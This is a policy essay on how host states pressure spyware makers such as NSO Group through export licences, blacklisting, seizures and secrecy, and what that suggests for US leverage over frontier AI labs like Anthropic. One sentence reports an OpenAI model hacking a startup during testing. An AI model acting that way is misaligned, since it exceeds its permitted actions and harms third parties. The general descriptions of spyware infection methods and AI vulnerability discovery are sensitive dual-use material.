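# Host state security pressure on frontier AI firms: lessons from commercial spyware

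## What host states can do to spyware makers and AI labs

Commercial spyware is software that private firms sell, mainly to governments, and that secretly takes data from phones or computers. A firm's host state is the country whose law and security agencies can reach the firm's offices, staff and files. For more than a decade, host states have had a say in which foreign governments spyware makers may supply. Since early 2026, the US government has put comparable pressure on frontier AI labs, the companies that build the most capable general AI models. The two industries differ a good deal, but both make things that intelligence agencies want for themselves and want to keep from their rivals. The spyware cases are older and better documented, so they may offer hints about where the AI disputes will go.

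### Spyware and the governments that buy it

The best-known spyware product is Pegasus, from the Israeli firm NSO Group. According to Chin-Rothmann's *Cyber Mercenaries*, it gives a government client the phone's audio and video, its location, the owner's conversations, and even the means to reset passwords. Encrypted messaging doesn't protect the target, because the spyware is on the phone itself. Early attacks required the target to click on a malicious link, but several makers have since moved to "zero-click" methods, which exploit security bugs and require no action from the target. One Israeli firm, QuaDream, sent calendar invitations for past dates, which didn't trigger an alert on the phone. Unlike a wiretap, which picks up conversations while it runs, spyware also gives access to everything stored on the device.

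Bromley and Maletta (2025), in *Export Controls and Spyware*, counted 43 spyware makers in 18 states, including 11 in Israel, nine in Italy and five in India, though they warn that their sources are thinner for China and Russia. Many more states buy spyware than host its makers. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre estimated in 2023 that more than 80 countries had bought spyware over the previous decade, and its newer figure for commercial intrusion software is around 100 (SOFX, *NCSC CEO Warns “Cybersecurity Naivety” Must End*, 2026). Most states cannot build such tools themselves, and even rich ones buy some of theirs.

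Governments buy and use spyware, host the companies that make it, and grant or deny their export licences, as Korzak (2026) points out in *The Key Challenges of Governing Commercial Spyware*. A ministry that judges a spyware firm's conduct may therefore belong to the same government as one of the firm's customers. Governments also protect the firms. When the United States acted against NSO in 2021, Israeli officials reportedly lobbied on the company's behalf. According to Chin-Rothmann, they argued that weaker Israeli firms would leave an opening for Russia or China. Korzak thinks a straightforward ban is effectively ruled out because states insist that spyware has lawful uses against serious crime and terrorism.

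### Why an AI model raises similar questions

Spyware gets into a phone through flaws in the phone's software, called vulnerabilities, and methods of taking advantage of them, called exploits. Finding these used to take rare human skill. In April 2026 the AI lab Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old and let an attacker remotely crash any machine running the system. The model also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

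A defender who learns of such a flaw can repair it, and an attacker can use it to break in. That makes the model a dual-use technology, with both civilian and military or intelligence uses. Anthropic withheld it from general release and gave it to its launch partners and about 40 other organisations. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, used the model even though its parent, the Defense Department, had blacklisted Anthropic. Semafor's *US National Security Agency reportedly using Mythos for hacking* describes offensive use. If that report is right, the NSA's relationship with Anthropic is roughly like a police force's relationship with a spyware vendor.

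Spyware and AI models are only roughly comparable, though. Spyware appears on official lists of dual-use goods, but Bromley and Maletta think "single-use" is a better term, since its makers design it solely for police and intelligence agencies. A general AI model also has ordinary uses, such as writing payroll software. Cutting off access to one may therefore affect many people who have nothing to do with hacking, whereas stopping a spyware export affects the government that wanted to buy it.

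### How an export licence works

An export licence is a government's permission to supply a controlled product, service or piece of know-how to a foreign buyer. Governments usually start from a control list when deciding what needs a licence. The most important list for spyware comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a forum of 42 states, founded in 1996, that agrees by consensus which military and dual-use items its members should control. Israel is not a member but applies the Arrangement's dual-use list anyway (Bromley and Brockmann 2026, *Good Practice Guide on Applying Export Controls to Transfers*).

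Wassenaar members added intrusion software to their export control list in 2013, after reports that western companies had equipped repressive governments during the Arab Spring. They defined it as software made or modified to avoid detection, or to defeat a device's protections, so as to extract or change data or take control. The entry covers the systems that generate, deliver or command such software. Negotiators told Just Security that they wanted to control surveillance products such as FinFisher, which its maker marketed to secret police, without restricting security researchers. But the wording was too broad, and companies and researchers complained that it described tools essential to ordinary computer security. In 2017 members added notes exempting the disclosure of vulnerabilities and the response to cyber incidents. They did not explicitly exempt penetration testing, in which defenders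 simulate an attack on their own systems. An entry covering AI models that find flaws would have the same problem, and it would probably be worse.

Once an item is on the list, the exporter applies to its own government for a licence, stating what the item does, who is buying it, who will use it and for what. Officials decide case by case and may attach conditions on later use. Bromley and Maletta report that EU governments issued 16 licences for intrusion-software systems in 2017 and refused 13. Wassenaar guidelines leave these decisions to national governments. They recommend a human rights test for conventional weapons but have no equivalent for dual-use items. EU members, however, must weigh the risk of internal repression when the buyer is a foreign army or security force.

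Governments can also use "catch-all" controls to require a licence to export items that are on no control list, by informing the exporter that it now needs one. The American version is the "is informed" letter, which Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes as a confidential written notice to a specific company. The Commerce Department used one in June 2026 to restrict foreign access to two Anthropic models.

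An export does not have to cross a border. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016), a rule of the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, also covers giving controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. Lawyers call this a deemed export, and it counts as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Suppose a Canadian engineer on a temporary visa works at a lab in San Francisco, and the government requires a licence to export the lab's model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to Canada. The lab would then also need a licence to show her the weights. The rule does not cover US citizens, permanent residents or certain protected persons, such as refugees.

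The law is much less settled where a customer only uses software that stays on the seller's servers. Some spyware firms appear to sell this way, and Bromley and Maletta expect states' choices on this point to affect whether those firms need licences. AI is normally sold this way. Harvard Law Review considers it a stretch to call a model's answer a release of the model, since the user never sees its weights or source code. The government would probably reply that a rival can send a model huge numbers of questions and train a copy on the answers.

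### The levers, and the price of refusing

A spyware maker or AI lab is independent to the extent that it is free to choose its customers, refuse particular uses of its product, decide what to research and whom to employ, and disclose what it does. A host state can influence these freedoms in several ways, and the consequences for a firm that refuses to comply vary a lot depending on the method.

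Export licences most directly affect which customers a firm can sell to. A firm that exports without a licence risks prosecution, and one that cannot get a licence loses the sale, which hurts most where the home market is small. States can also use licensing to encourage sales as well as block them. Israel's Defense Export Controls Agency (DECA), the Defense Ministry agency that licenses arms and spyware exports, has granted and withheld Pegasus licences to suit the country's alliances. Some firms respond with jurisdiction hopping, setting up subsidiaries or moving abroad to escape one country's controls. *Mythical Beasts* (Graham, Roberts and Bansal, 2025), whose dataset covers 561 companies, investors and individuals in 46 countries, found that the practice continued through 2024.

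States can use procurement to put pressure on both kinds of company. A state can offer a contract, set terms on how it will use the product, and leave if the seller objects. Losing that contract threatens the whole business of a spyware maker with few buyers other than governments. AI labs can refuse more easily. When Anthropic's Pentagon deal ended in a dispute over permitted uses, the Pentagon signed agreements with OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*. Anthropic lost a customer and its competitors benefited, but it went on to project $10.9 billion in revenue for the second quarter of 2026, more than it had made in all of 2025.

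Blacklisting reaches further because it affects what other parties may do. The US Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign parties that may not receive American technology without a licence. NSO and another Israeli spyware maker, Candiru, have been on it since 2021. A listed spyware firm cannot freely buy even the iPhones and PCs it searches for vulnerabilities. The United States was not the host state of either company, so a foreign government with enough control over suppliers can also put pressure on a firm. The nearest equivalent for a domestic supplier is a supply-chain-risk designation, a US government finding that the supplier is a security risk, which can bar it from government work. Blacklisting does not fully isolate a firm, however. Graham and colleagues report that an American company, Integrity Partners, invested in Candiru in early 2025 while it was still on the Entity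 List.

A host state can gain leverage over a lab through its staff in two ways. First, deemed-export rules let a government decide which employees may work with a controlled technology, and the June order to Anthropic expressly covered the company's own foreign workers, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. A lab is legally required to obey such an order, but doing so may lock out researchers it badly needs. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) adds that these could include the people able to fix the problem that worried the government. Second, a lab's staff may work inside the government. Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for offensive cyber operations, report claims* relays a Financial Times account of a handful of Anthropic engineers working inside the NSA to adapt the model. It is unclear what consequences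 the company would face if it recalled them.

Secrecy orders concern the fourth question, disclosure. A firm under a binding order cannot tell customers or the public why it has changed course without risking prosecution. Not every confidential letter prevents disclosure. Anthropic announced the June order itself, and Bloomberg published the text four days after the company received it. In the spyware trade, silence is more common and often suits both sides. Korzak says outsiders cannot see licensing decisions, and Bromley and Maletta name only Britain and Switzerland as publishing dual-use licence data in enough detail to identify spyware.

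Governments can also use investment screening to claim a say over who owns or funds a firm. A firm that defies them can have a sale blocked or lose the investor's money. Ownership can also bring a firm within reach of another state. The number of US-based investors in Graham and colleagues' sample rose from 11 to 31 in 2024, making the United States the largest source of investors.

The last lever is informal pressure, a government request backed by possible penalties or favours but not by a formal legal order. Refusing carries no formal penalty, but the consequences depend on which of the other levers officials are willing to use. In the government's account, which Rozenshtein summarises, officials asked Anthropic to fix a weakness in one model's safeguards or withdraw the model, and the licence order came only after Anthropic refused. Anthropic maintains that the weakness was minor and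 that other public models shared it. Even if Anthropic is right, a lab that gets a similar request now has some idea of what may follow a refusal. Informal pressure is also difficult to challenge, because a firm that gives in has no order to take to court.

### When less independence is better

A spyware maker with complete freedom on all four questions could sell to any secret police force that paid. Few people would want that, and some heads of AI labs do not want the same freedom for themselves. Days before the June order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the government should be able to block a frontier model that outside assessors find too dangerous. He also asked for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reports that a Democrat and a Republican in Congress introduced an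 "AI Kill Switch Act" in July, after an OpenAI model in testing hacked a technology startup. Such a law would greatly reduce the labs' independence. But unlike a security agency that phones a lab in private, legislators would have to argue for the law in public, and voters could punish them for it.

Export licensing rules do not guarantee good licensing decisions. Human Rights Watch's *Bulgaria Licensed Surveillance Exports to Rights Violators* (2026) documents that Bulgaria, an EU member with all the licensing controls described above, approved surveillance exports between 2018 and 2023 to countries likely to use them for repression, including Azerbaijan. The main international attempt to do better is the Pall Mall Process, which Britain and France launched in 2024. Twenty-seven states have endorsed its non-binding code of practice, but Israel has not. Voluntary guidelines for the industry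 followed in November 2026. *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process* (Starks, 2026) reports that human rights groups say the guidelines fall short.

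## NSO Group and Israel's use of export licences

Israeli law treats foreign policy as a proper reason to allow or block a spyware sale. The Israel Ministry of Defense's *Defense Export Control Law, 5766-2007* (2007), an unofficial English translation of the statute, lists the law's purposes as national security, foreign relations, international obligations and "other vital interests of the State". Human rights are included only where an international obligation covers them. The Defense Export Control Agency (DECA), which dates from July 2006, has similar aims. Its tasks include preventing damage to Israel's international relations, according to the Israel Ministry of Defense's *Defense Exports Control Agency (DECA)*, and its director tells exporters in the agency's *Message from Director* that "political considerations" are among the factors it balances.

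So an official is arguably just applying the law when they block a sale because it would anger a powerful neighbour, or approve one because the buyer is a useful friend. It is harder to establish how often officials have done this with Pegasus.

### From sales pitch to disconnection

Pegasus falls under the law largely because of who buys it. Israel controls items on the Wassenaar dual-use list when they are meant for "defense use", which includes use by police forces and intelligence services as well as armies. NSO says it sells only to these buyers. Selling Pegasus to a drug squad therefore requires the same kind of Israeli approval as selling missiles to an army.

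Before NSO can pitch to a foreign interior ministry, it must be on the defence export register and have a marketing licence. The law defines marketing so broadly that it can include an unpaid conversation that does not lead to a sale. The committee that advises on these licences includes Defence Ministry staff, two people from the Foreign Ministry and, for dual-use goods, one from the trade ministry. The defence minister can also add people from the army, the police, the prison service, the domestic security service and Mossad, the foreign intelligence agency. Some of them presumably have views on which foreign services they want to build ties with. If the Defence and Foreign Ministries cannot agree, the dispute goes up through senior officials to a group of ministers chaired by the prime minister.

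Since about 2018, some sales have not needed a marketing licence. The Defence Ministry confirmed to Reuters in August 2019 that it was granting exemptions for certain products and countries, according to The Algemeiner's *Israel Eases Rules on Cyber Weapons Exports Despite Criticism*. Daniel Reisner, a lawyer for many Israeli cyber firms, said this could save up to four months in a process that had taken new companies close to a year. The ministry said firms still needed an export licence.

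DECA decides separately whether to grant an export licence, and a marketing licence does not commit it to doing so. It must consult the Foreign Ministry again, and it can demand a declaration of intended use from the end user and a certificate from the buyer's government. The export licence requirement also covers services, including training, maintenance and upgrades. This matters a great deal for spyware because phone makers keep fixing the flaws it relies on, so a customer who stops getting updates may soon be unable to infect any phones.

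DECA can add or change conditions at any time after the sale. If the licence names the user and the purpose, NSO needs a further licence before it can let the customer pass Pegasus to someone else or put it to a new use. The company must report annually on its licensed activity, keep records of each deal for ten years and let ministry staff onto its premises to check compliance. Exporting without a licence, or outside its terms, carries up to three years in prison, or five if the breach concerns a restriction on particular countries.

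DECA can also suspend or revoke a licence. It must normally hear the company first, but in urgent cases it can suspend the licence at once. NSO may appeal to the ministry's own director general, though reasons of foreign relations "will not constitute as an argument against" DECA's decision. This awkwardly translated clause seems to mean that the company cannot dispute the ministry's judgement of what Israel's foreign relations require.

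Israel cannot order a foreign police force to stop using Pegasus, but it can forbid NSO to serve that force, and NSO can shut the system down. *Staatstrojaner Pegasus wird alle 40 Minuten eingesetzt* (Meister) includes the full transcript of a June 2022 hearing in which NSO's general counsel, Chaim Gelfand, described the company's safeguards to a European Parliament committee. He said customers sign an undertaking, which goes to the Israeli government, to use Pegasus only against crime and terrorism. Each system keeps a log that the customer cannot erase, and NSO asks to see it when someone makes a credible allegation of misuse. Gelfand said such checks had led NSO to shut down systems and end a number of contracts, but he would not say whether the customers affected included Poland or Hungary.

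### Licences as diplomacy

Much of what the public knows about the politics of these licences comes from a year-long investigation by Ronen Bergman and Mark Mazzetti, published in the New York Times Magazine in January 2022, which described governments moving closer to Israel after obtaining Pegasus. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' summary of their findings, *How Israel's Pegasus Spyware Stoked Surveillance Debate*, Mexico and Panama started voting Israel's way on some matters at the UN General Assembly after receiving the spyware. Nearly every country that signed the 2020 Abraham Accords, which normalised relations between Israel and several Arab states, received it too. According to ThePrint's account of the investigation, Pegasus and a missile system were the centre of a $2 billion package of weapons and intelligence equipment for India in 2017.

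Poland bought Pegasus the same year. According to a draft report for the European Parliament (2023), the purchase came not long after a July meeting between Benjamin Netanyahu, then Israel's prime minister, and the leaders of Poland and its central European neighbours. The leaders allegedly discussed cooperation on high technology and the security of citizens.

Any of these sales would have needed the ministry's approval, and the UN votes are on record, but the evidence linking the two is mostly timing. Israeli officials deny any quid pro quo, and the Council on Foreign Relations notes that other factors could have influenced the votes. A government that is already warming to Israel is also more likely to get a licence, so the better relations may have come before the sale. Gelfand put NSO's total, past and present, at about 60 customers in 45 countries. A fair test would compare how all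 45 voted before and after they bought Pegasus, but the published examples cover only a handful.

Still, the licences probably played some part in Israel's diplomacy. Asked in 2019 about using such technology to form bonds with neighbours that shunned formal ties, Isaac Ben Israel, whom Reuters called the father of Israel's cyber sector, replied, "This is a legitimate tool in diplomacy." The Irish Times' *How Israel used NSO spyware as diplomatic calling card* traces the practice back to Israeli arms sales in the 1950s.

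The Saudi case is stronger evidence because it includes a refusal and a reversal. According to Middle East Eye's *Pegasus*, which summarises the New York Times account, the Defence Ministry at first declined to renew the Saudi licence because the kingdom had abused the software. This was apparently a reference to the case of Jamal Khashoggi, the columnist whom Saudi agents murdered in Istanbul in 2018. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman then telephoned Netanyahu, and Saudi Arabia got its authorisation back. If this is right, the ministry's officials refused a licence over abuse, as critics of the industry want them to, and the prime minister's office overruled them. The 2007 law allows a disputed licence to reach the prime minister, but the process it sets out does not include a call from the customer.

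Some accounts go further and describe an exchange. Citing the New York Times, Marwa Fatafta of the digital rights group Access Now told a European Parliament hearing in July 2022 that Israel restored Pegasus in return for permission for Israeli airliners to cross Saudi airspace (transcript in *Viele Staatstrojaner kommen aus Israel*, edited by Julien Schat). The refusal, the call and the renewal are reported events, but establishing an exchange requires evidence of what each side understood the terms to be. The same events are consistent with Netanyahu wanting good relations with Riyadh and asking for nothing specific.

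Israel has also turned down buyers with much better human rights records than Saudi Arabia's. In March 2022, the Guardian quoted people with direct knowledge as saying that Ukraine had sought Pegasus since at least 2019 and that Israel had refused for fear of angering Russia. The Times of Israel's *Fearing Russian response, Israel reportedly refused Ukraine requests for NSO spyware* adds that a senior Ukrainian intelligence official said the US government had supported the request. The last reported refusal came in August 2021, months before the Russian invasion. Israel had reason to be cautious because Russia had a substantial military presence in Syria, just across Israel's northern border.

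Estonia got further, as Israel first approved the sale, apparently unaware that the Estonians meant to use Pegasus on Russian phones, according to eesti.ca's account of New York Times reporting. Digital Watch's *Israel blocked sale of Pegasus software to Ukraine and Estonia*, drawing on the same newspaper, reports that Russia told Israel of the plan and that the deal then collapsed. Accounts differ on whether Estonia had made a large down payment on a $30 million purchase or a down payment of $30 million.

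The motive is better supported here than in the Mexican or Panamanian case. People close to the decisions described it to reporters, and NSO had no evident commercial reason to refuse willing customers. The Defence Ministry did not confirm or deny the story, but said that export decisions "take into account security and strategic considerations". The refusals also show that the licensing system depends little on the buyer's conduct, since the reported objection to Ukraine and Estonia was about whose phones they would hack.

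NSO needed an Israeli export licence to sell to foreign customers, but it could refuse customers on its own. Reisner, who sat on an ethics committee at the company, told Reuters that it had voluntarily turned down $200 million of business between 2016 and 2018.

### The Amnesty petition

People outside the government have struggled to challenge these decisions. Amnesty International backed a petition asking the Tel Aviv District Court to order the Defence Ministry to revoke NSO's export licence. The petitioners claimed that NSO's customers had used its spyware against journalists and activists, including in Morocco and Saudi Arabia, and against an Amnesty employee.

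The court rejected the petition in 2020. According to The Jerusalem Post, the court found the ministry's licensing process thorough and sensitive, and accepted that the ministry kept supervising companies after licensing them. It also held that the petitioners had not provided enough evidence of an attempt to monitor a human rights activist. Danna Ingleton of Amnesty called the ruling "disgraceful" and said the court had ignored mountains of evidence that NSO's customers had targeted human rights defenders.

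A court may have good reasons to defer to a defence ministry on secret matters, and the petitioners did carry the burden of proof. But the parties best placed to prove misuse were the customer, who would not admit it, and NSO, which treats its customers' names as confidential. The log that Gelfand later described to the European Parliament might have shown whether someone had targeted the Amnesty employee, but the petitioners had no way to see it. The 2007 law's appeal procedure is for exporters contesting a refusal, so someone whose phone a licensed customer has hacked cannot use it.

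### The list of 37 countries

In November 2021 Israel cut the number of countries on its approved list for cyber exports from 102 to 37. *Israel defense ministry slashes cyber export list, drops Saudi Arabia, UAE* (Orbach, 2021) first reported the change late that month and dated the new list to the start of November. The list consisted mainly of western European states, the United States and Canada, with a few others such as India, Japan and South Korea. It omitted Morocco, Mexico, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, as well as Poland and Hungary, though most other EU members remained.

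Israel probably did not bar sales to the countries missing from the list, although some reports said it had. The Record's *Israel restricts cyberweapons export list by two-thirds, from 102 to 37 countries* later added that firms could still sell to a country off the list if they got a special permit. The Israeli law firm Herzog uses "permitted countries" to mean states for which exporters need no marketing licence when the product is unclassified. If Orbach's list was of that kind, exporters lost this exemption for 65 countries but could still apply for a licence. The ministry would not confirm to Ynet that it had revoked any licences.

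In December DECA also rewrote the declaration that buyers must sign, which now required them to promise to use the technology only against terrorism and serious crime. Forrester (2021) quotes an appendix under which expressing "an opinion or criticism" about the state does not in itself count as terrorism. This closed a gap, since many governments call their critics terrorists. A buyer who broke the promise would immediately lose the use of the system, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Defense Ministry to tighten regulation on cyber exports*.

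The dates of these changes suggest damage control rather than oversight. The new list came out at about the time the United States blacklisted NSO and Candiru, and a week after Israeli and French officials met secretly about the possible hacking of President Emmanuel Macron's phone. Orbach could not establish whether the ministry had known what the Americans were planning. The new declaration came days after a White House statement that NSO's software posed "a serious counterintelligence and security risk to US personnel", and three days before an American summit on democracy with surveillance technology on the agenda. DW's *Israel monitoring cyber exports closer* (2021) connects the White House statement to reports that nine State Department officials had been hacked.

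*Israel tightens cyber export supervision, ahead of US Summit for Democracy* (Kogosowski, 2021) reports that the ministry described the declaration differently, as one of a series of measures over several years. However, the best-known change from those years was the 2018 exemption, which loosened the rules. Netanyahu defended looser regulation in June 2019, telling a conference that Israel should take the "considerable risk" of "regulating less in order to grow more".

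The cut looks mainly like a response to foreign anger, particularly American anger, though there is a case against that reading. Dropping Morocco and the UAE did diplomatic harm, and Defence Minister Benny Gantz was in Morocco the day before the story broke. The Jerusalem Post suggested that the defence establishment might have decided that the harm NSO was doing to Israel's image now outweighed the case for saving the company. Even a rule that a government adopts under pressure can restrain it. But none of the ministry's statements from 2021 named a customer that Israel had cut off for abuse, which would have been evidence of real oversight. Agence Europe's *Pegasus spyware was sold to 14 Member States* reports that after Members of the European Parliament visited Israel in July 2022, their rapporteur, Sophie in 't Veld, spoke of a "lack of effectiveness of safeguards".

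Israel has since been relaxing its export rules again. The Israel Ministry of Defense's *Israel MOD Advances Major Reform to Boost Defense Exports* (2025) announced a much longer list of countries exempt from marketing licences and a single licensing stage for most unclassified products. *Israel Streamlines Defence Export Licensing Reform* (2026), from the Indian news agency ANI, reported that a committee of the Knesset, Israel's parliament, approved the first stage of the reform in August 2026. The changes concern defence exports in general, and neither source mentions spyware. The ministry also promised stronger enforcement. If the changes do apply to spyware, they would restore some of the shortcuts that Israel removed in 2021.

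### Shalev Hulio's passport

NSO has long maintained that it operates independently of the Israeli government, apart from needing its approval for exports. *Co-Founder of Controversial Spyware Firm Had Israeli Diplomatic Passport* (Esquivel Golcher, Jaccard and Blau, July 2026) reports evidence that is hard to reconcile with this claim. Panamanian migration records show that NSO's co-founder Shalev Hulio entered the country on 3 December 2013 with an Israeli diplomatic passport. They list his profession as "diplomat" and the purpose of his visit as "recreation", and he told immigration officers that he would stay at the Israeli embassy. NSO had sold Pegasus to Panama the year before, under a contract that Hulio signed.

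The reporters, who worked with the investigative network OCCRP, checked the identification against several sources. The entry is under "Shalev Holy", a spelling Hulio had also used on the Pegasus contract. The identity number matches his Israeli corporate records, and the date of birth matches company filings in Britain and Luxembourg. Documents from a Panamanian wiretapping investigation also refer to his diplomatic status, and a former senior official confirmed it anonymously.

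Hulio called the allegations about the passport and his supposed role as a representative of Israel "entirely false and categorically denied". The Israeli defence and foreign ministries did not respond to the reporters. The evidence about the passport would be hard to explain if he did not carry it, but the evidence that he represented the state is much weaker. Eitay Mack, an Israeli human rights lawyer, suggested that Israel may have given such help because NSO worked in places where no Israeli could work safely without government protection. A state might do that for an exporter it valued without directing the exporter's business. Mack, however, thinks the separation between NSO and the government could be "a smokescreen".

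NSO has not always distanced itself from Israel in public. *Keeping Pegasus on the wing* (Kotliar and Carmi, 2023) examined 293 of the company's public statements and documents from January 2019 to July 2022, when it was campaigning to repair its reputation. The paper found that NSO combined patriotic appeals to Israelis with the language of corporate ethics used by Silicon Valley firms. In one Israeli interview, Hulio said the founders had agreed to help European intelligence agencies because, as Israelis, they could not refuse a chance to save lives. A company can be patriotic in this way and still be independent, but a foreign buyer might reasonably wonder what it would do if Israeli intelligence asked for a favour.

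### Poland and the buyer's risk

Poland's Central Anti-Corruption Bureau (CBA) ran Pegasus under the previous government, led by the Law and Justice party, and used it to monitor hundreds of people, including political opponents. On 2 December 2026 Prime Minister Donald Tusk wrote that Pegasus's Israeli owner "had full access to the information collected in this way". *Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping* (Starks, 2026) reports that NSO did not respond. NSO had denied similar claims before. In 2024, after WhatsApp argued in its lawsuit that NSO ran the spyware itself, an NSO spokesman said that only clients operated the system and that no NSO employee could see what it gathered.

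Polish investigators have established less than Tusk alleges. The Jerusalem Post's *Poland questions Israeli spyware security, expands cooperation with Turkey* reports the findings that prosecutors released in October. Experts from Poland's Internal Security Agency concluded that the CBA lacked the passwords to some administrator accounts. NSO had "exclusive control" of the part of the system that infected phones, and the collected data passed through servers outside Poland that the bureau could not control. NSO was therefore technically able to read intercepted material, but the investigators could not tell whether it ever did. Tusk nonetheless said it was "beyond any doubt" that NSO worked with Israeli intelligence. Ernest Bejda, a former head of the CBA, denies that Israeli authorities obtained Polish surveillance data.

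If the technical findings hold up, they are hard to reconcile with what Gelfand told the European Parliament in 2022. He said that NSO did not operate Pegasus, could not see how it was used, and had built no back doors into it. In 't Veld pressed him at the time about a former employee who had told the New Yorker that NSO could see all its customers' data. Amnesty's reading of NSO's internal documents also suggests that the company has access. Amnesty told Starks that NSO runs the infrastructure that delivers the spyware and monitors customers' systems. This does not prove that anyone in Israel read Polish intercepts, but it does suggest that a buyer is relying on the vendor's restraint.

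Israeli law adds to the worry, because ministry staff can enter an exporter's premises and demand documents to check that it is complying with its licences. The law does not mention intercepts belonging to a foreign police force, and it would be a stretch to use these powers to obtain them. But if a vendor can read a customer's data, its own government might find a way to read it too, either through the law or by asking the vendor.

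The same arrangement can also protect people. A vendor needs some control over a system after the sale to investigate abuse or cut off an abusive customer, and a customer with complete control could ignore both the vendor and the licence. In principle, NSO could keep the power to stop new infections without having access to the intercepts, which would be stored on servers that only the customer can open. Outsiders would have to inspect the system to know whether it worked that way, and Amnesty complains that no independent audit exists.

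Poland had its own check that might have caught the problem. Pegasus needed a security accreditation before the CBA could use it with classified information, but it never received one, according to a May 2025 notice from the national prosecutor's office (Prokuratura Krajowa, *Aktualności Prokuratury Krajowej*). *Poland charges former security chiefs over use of Pegasus spyware* (Notes from Poland, 2026) reports that in February 2026 prosecutors charged two former heads of Polish security agencies with approving the system despite knowing of legal shortcomings. Both men deny wrongdoing.

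## Israel's seizure of NSO files during the WhatsApp lawsuit

On 29 October 2019, WhatsApp and its owner Facebook (now Meta) sued NSO in California, alleging that NSO had used WhatsApp to send spyware to about 1,400 phones and other devices. The lawsuit was a bigger threat to NSO than Amnesty's petition in Tel Aviv because American lawsuits include discovery, a stage before trial in which each side must hand over relevant internal documents.

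*WhatsApp Inc. v. NSO Group Technologies Limited* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024) explains how NSO's customers installed Pegasus on target phones. They used a modified version of WhatsApp to send specially made messages through WhatsApp's servers. The target phone sent back details of its operating system and memory, which an ordinary WhatsApp user cannot obtain, and these helped the modified program install Pegasus. The evidence showed that Pegasus code passed through servers in California 43 times in May 2019, which helped give Judge Phyllis Hamilton's court jurisdiction over NSO, an Israeli company. WhatsApp accused NSO of breaking federal and state computer-crime laws and WhatsApp's terms of service.

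Israel was not a party to the case but took an early interest in it. *Israel Maneuvered to Prevent Disclosure of State Secrets amid WhatsApp vs NSO* (Rueckert and Pfenniger, 2024) describes a leaked invoice showing that Israel's Justice Ministry paid an American law firm more than $88,000 for its work in February 2020. The next month, NSO's lawyers drafted a motion asking the court to dismiss the case. A leaked draft contains edits apparently made by an Israeli official, the government's lawyers and NSO's side. The filed version omitted the draft's mention of Israel's own use of NSO technology and included some of the ministry's apparent suggestions word for word.

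Maggie Gardner, a law professor at Cornell, told the reporters that such editing was not "presumptively inappropriate" as long as NSO did not present the filing as solely its own views. That seems reasonable where a government is protecting real secrets. But the motion also argued that NSO had acted for foreign governments, and a judge weighing that argument might have wanted to know whether Israel was an NSO customer.

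### The claim to immunity

Foreign states are largely immune from lawsuits in American courts, and NSO argued that it should be too. It said that even if WhatsApp's allegations were true, it had acted as an agent of its government customers and was therefore entitled to the "conduct-based immunity" that judge-made law gives to foreign officials acting in their official capacity. The argument has some logic, because if a foreign police officer cannot be sued for hacking a phone on duty, plaintiffs could get around that immunity by suing the contractor who supplied the tool.

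Hamilton rejected NSO's immunity argument in 2020 because NSO had not shown that the case would enforce a rule of law against a foreign state. NSO appealed and lost for a different reason. Forrest (2021) wrote for the federal appeals court in *WhatsApp Inc. v. NSO Group Technologies Limited* that the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act alone determines which organisations are immune. The Act covers states, their agencies, and companies that are organs of a state or majority-owned by one. A company outside that definition cannot rely on the immunity rules for individual officials instead.

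NSO's argument that it acted as its customers' agent fit poorly with its statement to the court that it gave them only advice and technical support, which made it sound more like a supplier. It might have had a better chance of immunity if it had claimed to be an organ of the Israeli state, but saying so in open court would probably have made it hard to sell spyware to any other state.

In April 2022, NSO Group asked the US Supreme Court whether private agents of foreign governments "may never under any circumstances" seek this kind of immunity (NSO Group, 2022). In January 2023, the court declined to hear the appeal.

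### The order from Tel Aviv

The seizure happened in July 2020, early in the immunity dispute. According to the Guardian's account of the leaked emails, quoted in *When Israeli National Security Trumps U.S. Lawsuits* (Uren, 2024), senior Israeli officials met NSO's representatives the day after the company received WhatsApp's request for documents. Three days later, officials called an urgent meeting and presented an order from a Tel Aviv court. The order let the government search NSO's office, get into its computers and take files, and it barred NSO from giving documents or technical material to any outsider without Israel's permission.

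The government's stated reason was that disclosure could cause "grave damage" to Israel's national security and foreign relations. Rueckert and Pfenniger describe a 2020 document in which NSO's lawyers listed what they feared discovery might cover, including contracts, the full customer list with its "U.S. customers", and information about the hacking of Jeff Bezos or the killing of Khashoggi. Uren cautions that this does not mean NSO had anything sensational on either matter, since lawyers preparing for discovery have to consider the worst case.

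The court order was secret, and a gag order stopped Israeli media from reporting the seizure. The gag order mentioned the WhatsApp case, which suggests the lawsuit prompted it. The public learned of the seizure only in July 2024, when the journalism nonprofit Forbidden Stories and its partners published their investigation.

### How far to trust the leak

The investigation draws on more than a million emails and files from the Justice Ministry. A group calling itself Anonymous for Justice claimed responsibility for the hack, and the nonprofit Distributed Denial of Secrets passed the material to Forbidden Stories. Amnesty International's *Israel’s attempt to sway WhatsApp case casts doubt on its ability to* reports that its Security Lab could not cryptographically verify the emails, because they had been converted to a web-page format without detailed metadata. The lab found no obvious signs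 of tampering in the PDFs and Word documents that the reporters cited.

The lab also found indications that the hackers were in Iran's time zone, and their methods resembled those of earlier operations that security companies have attributed to Iran-linked groups. Such a group would have a motive to embarrass Israel and could have hidden a few forgeries among many real documents.

For the seizure, however, the reporters also had background sources and an official Israeli document from outside the leak. Uren notes that the ministry said it had found no breach of its systems but did not deny that the documents were authentic. The evidence for the edits is weaker. The draft matches the filed motion, but a forger could have copied the public version. The seizure almost certainly happened, and the edits probably did too.

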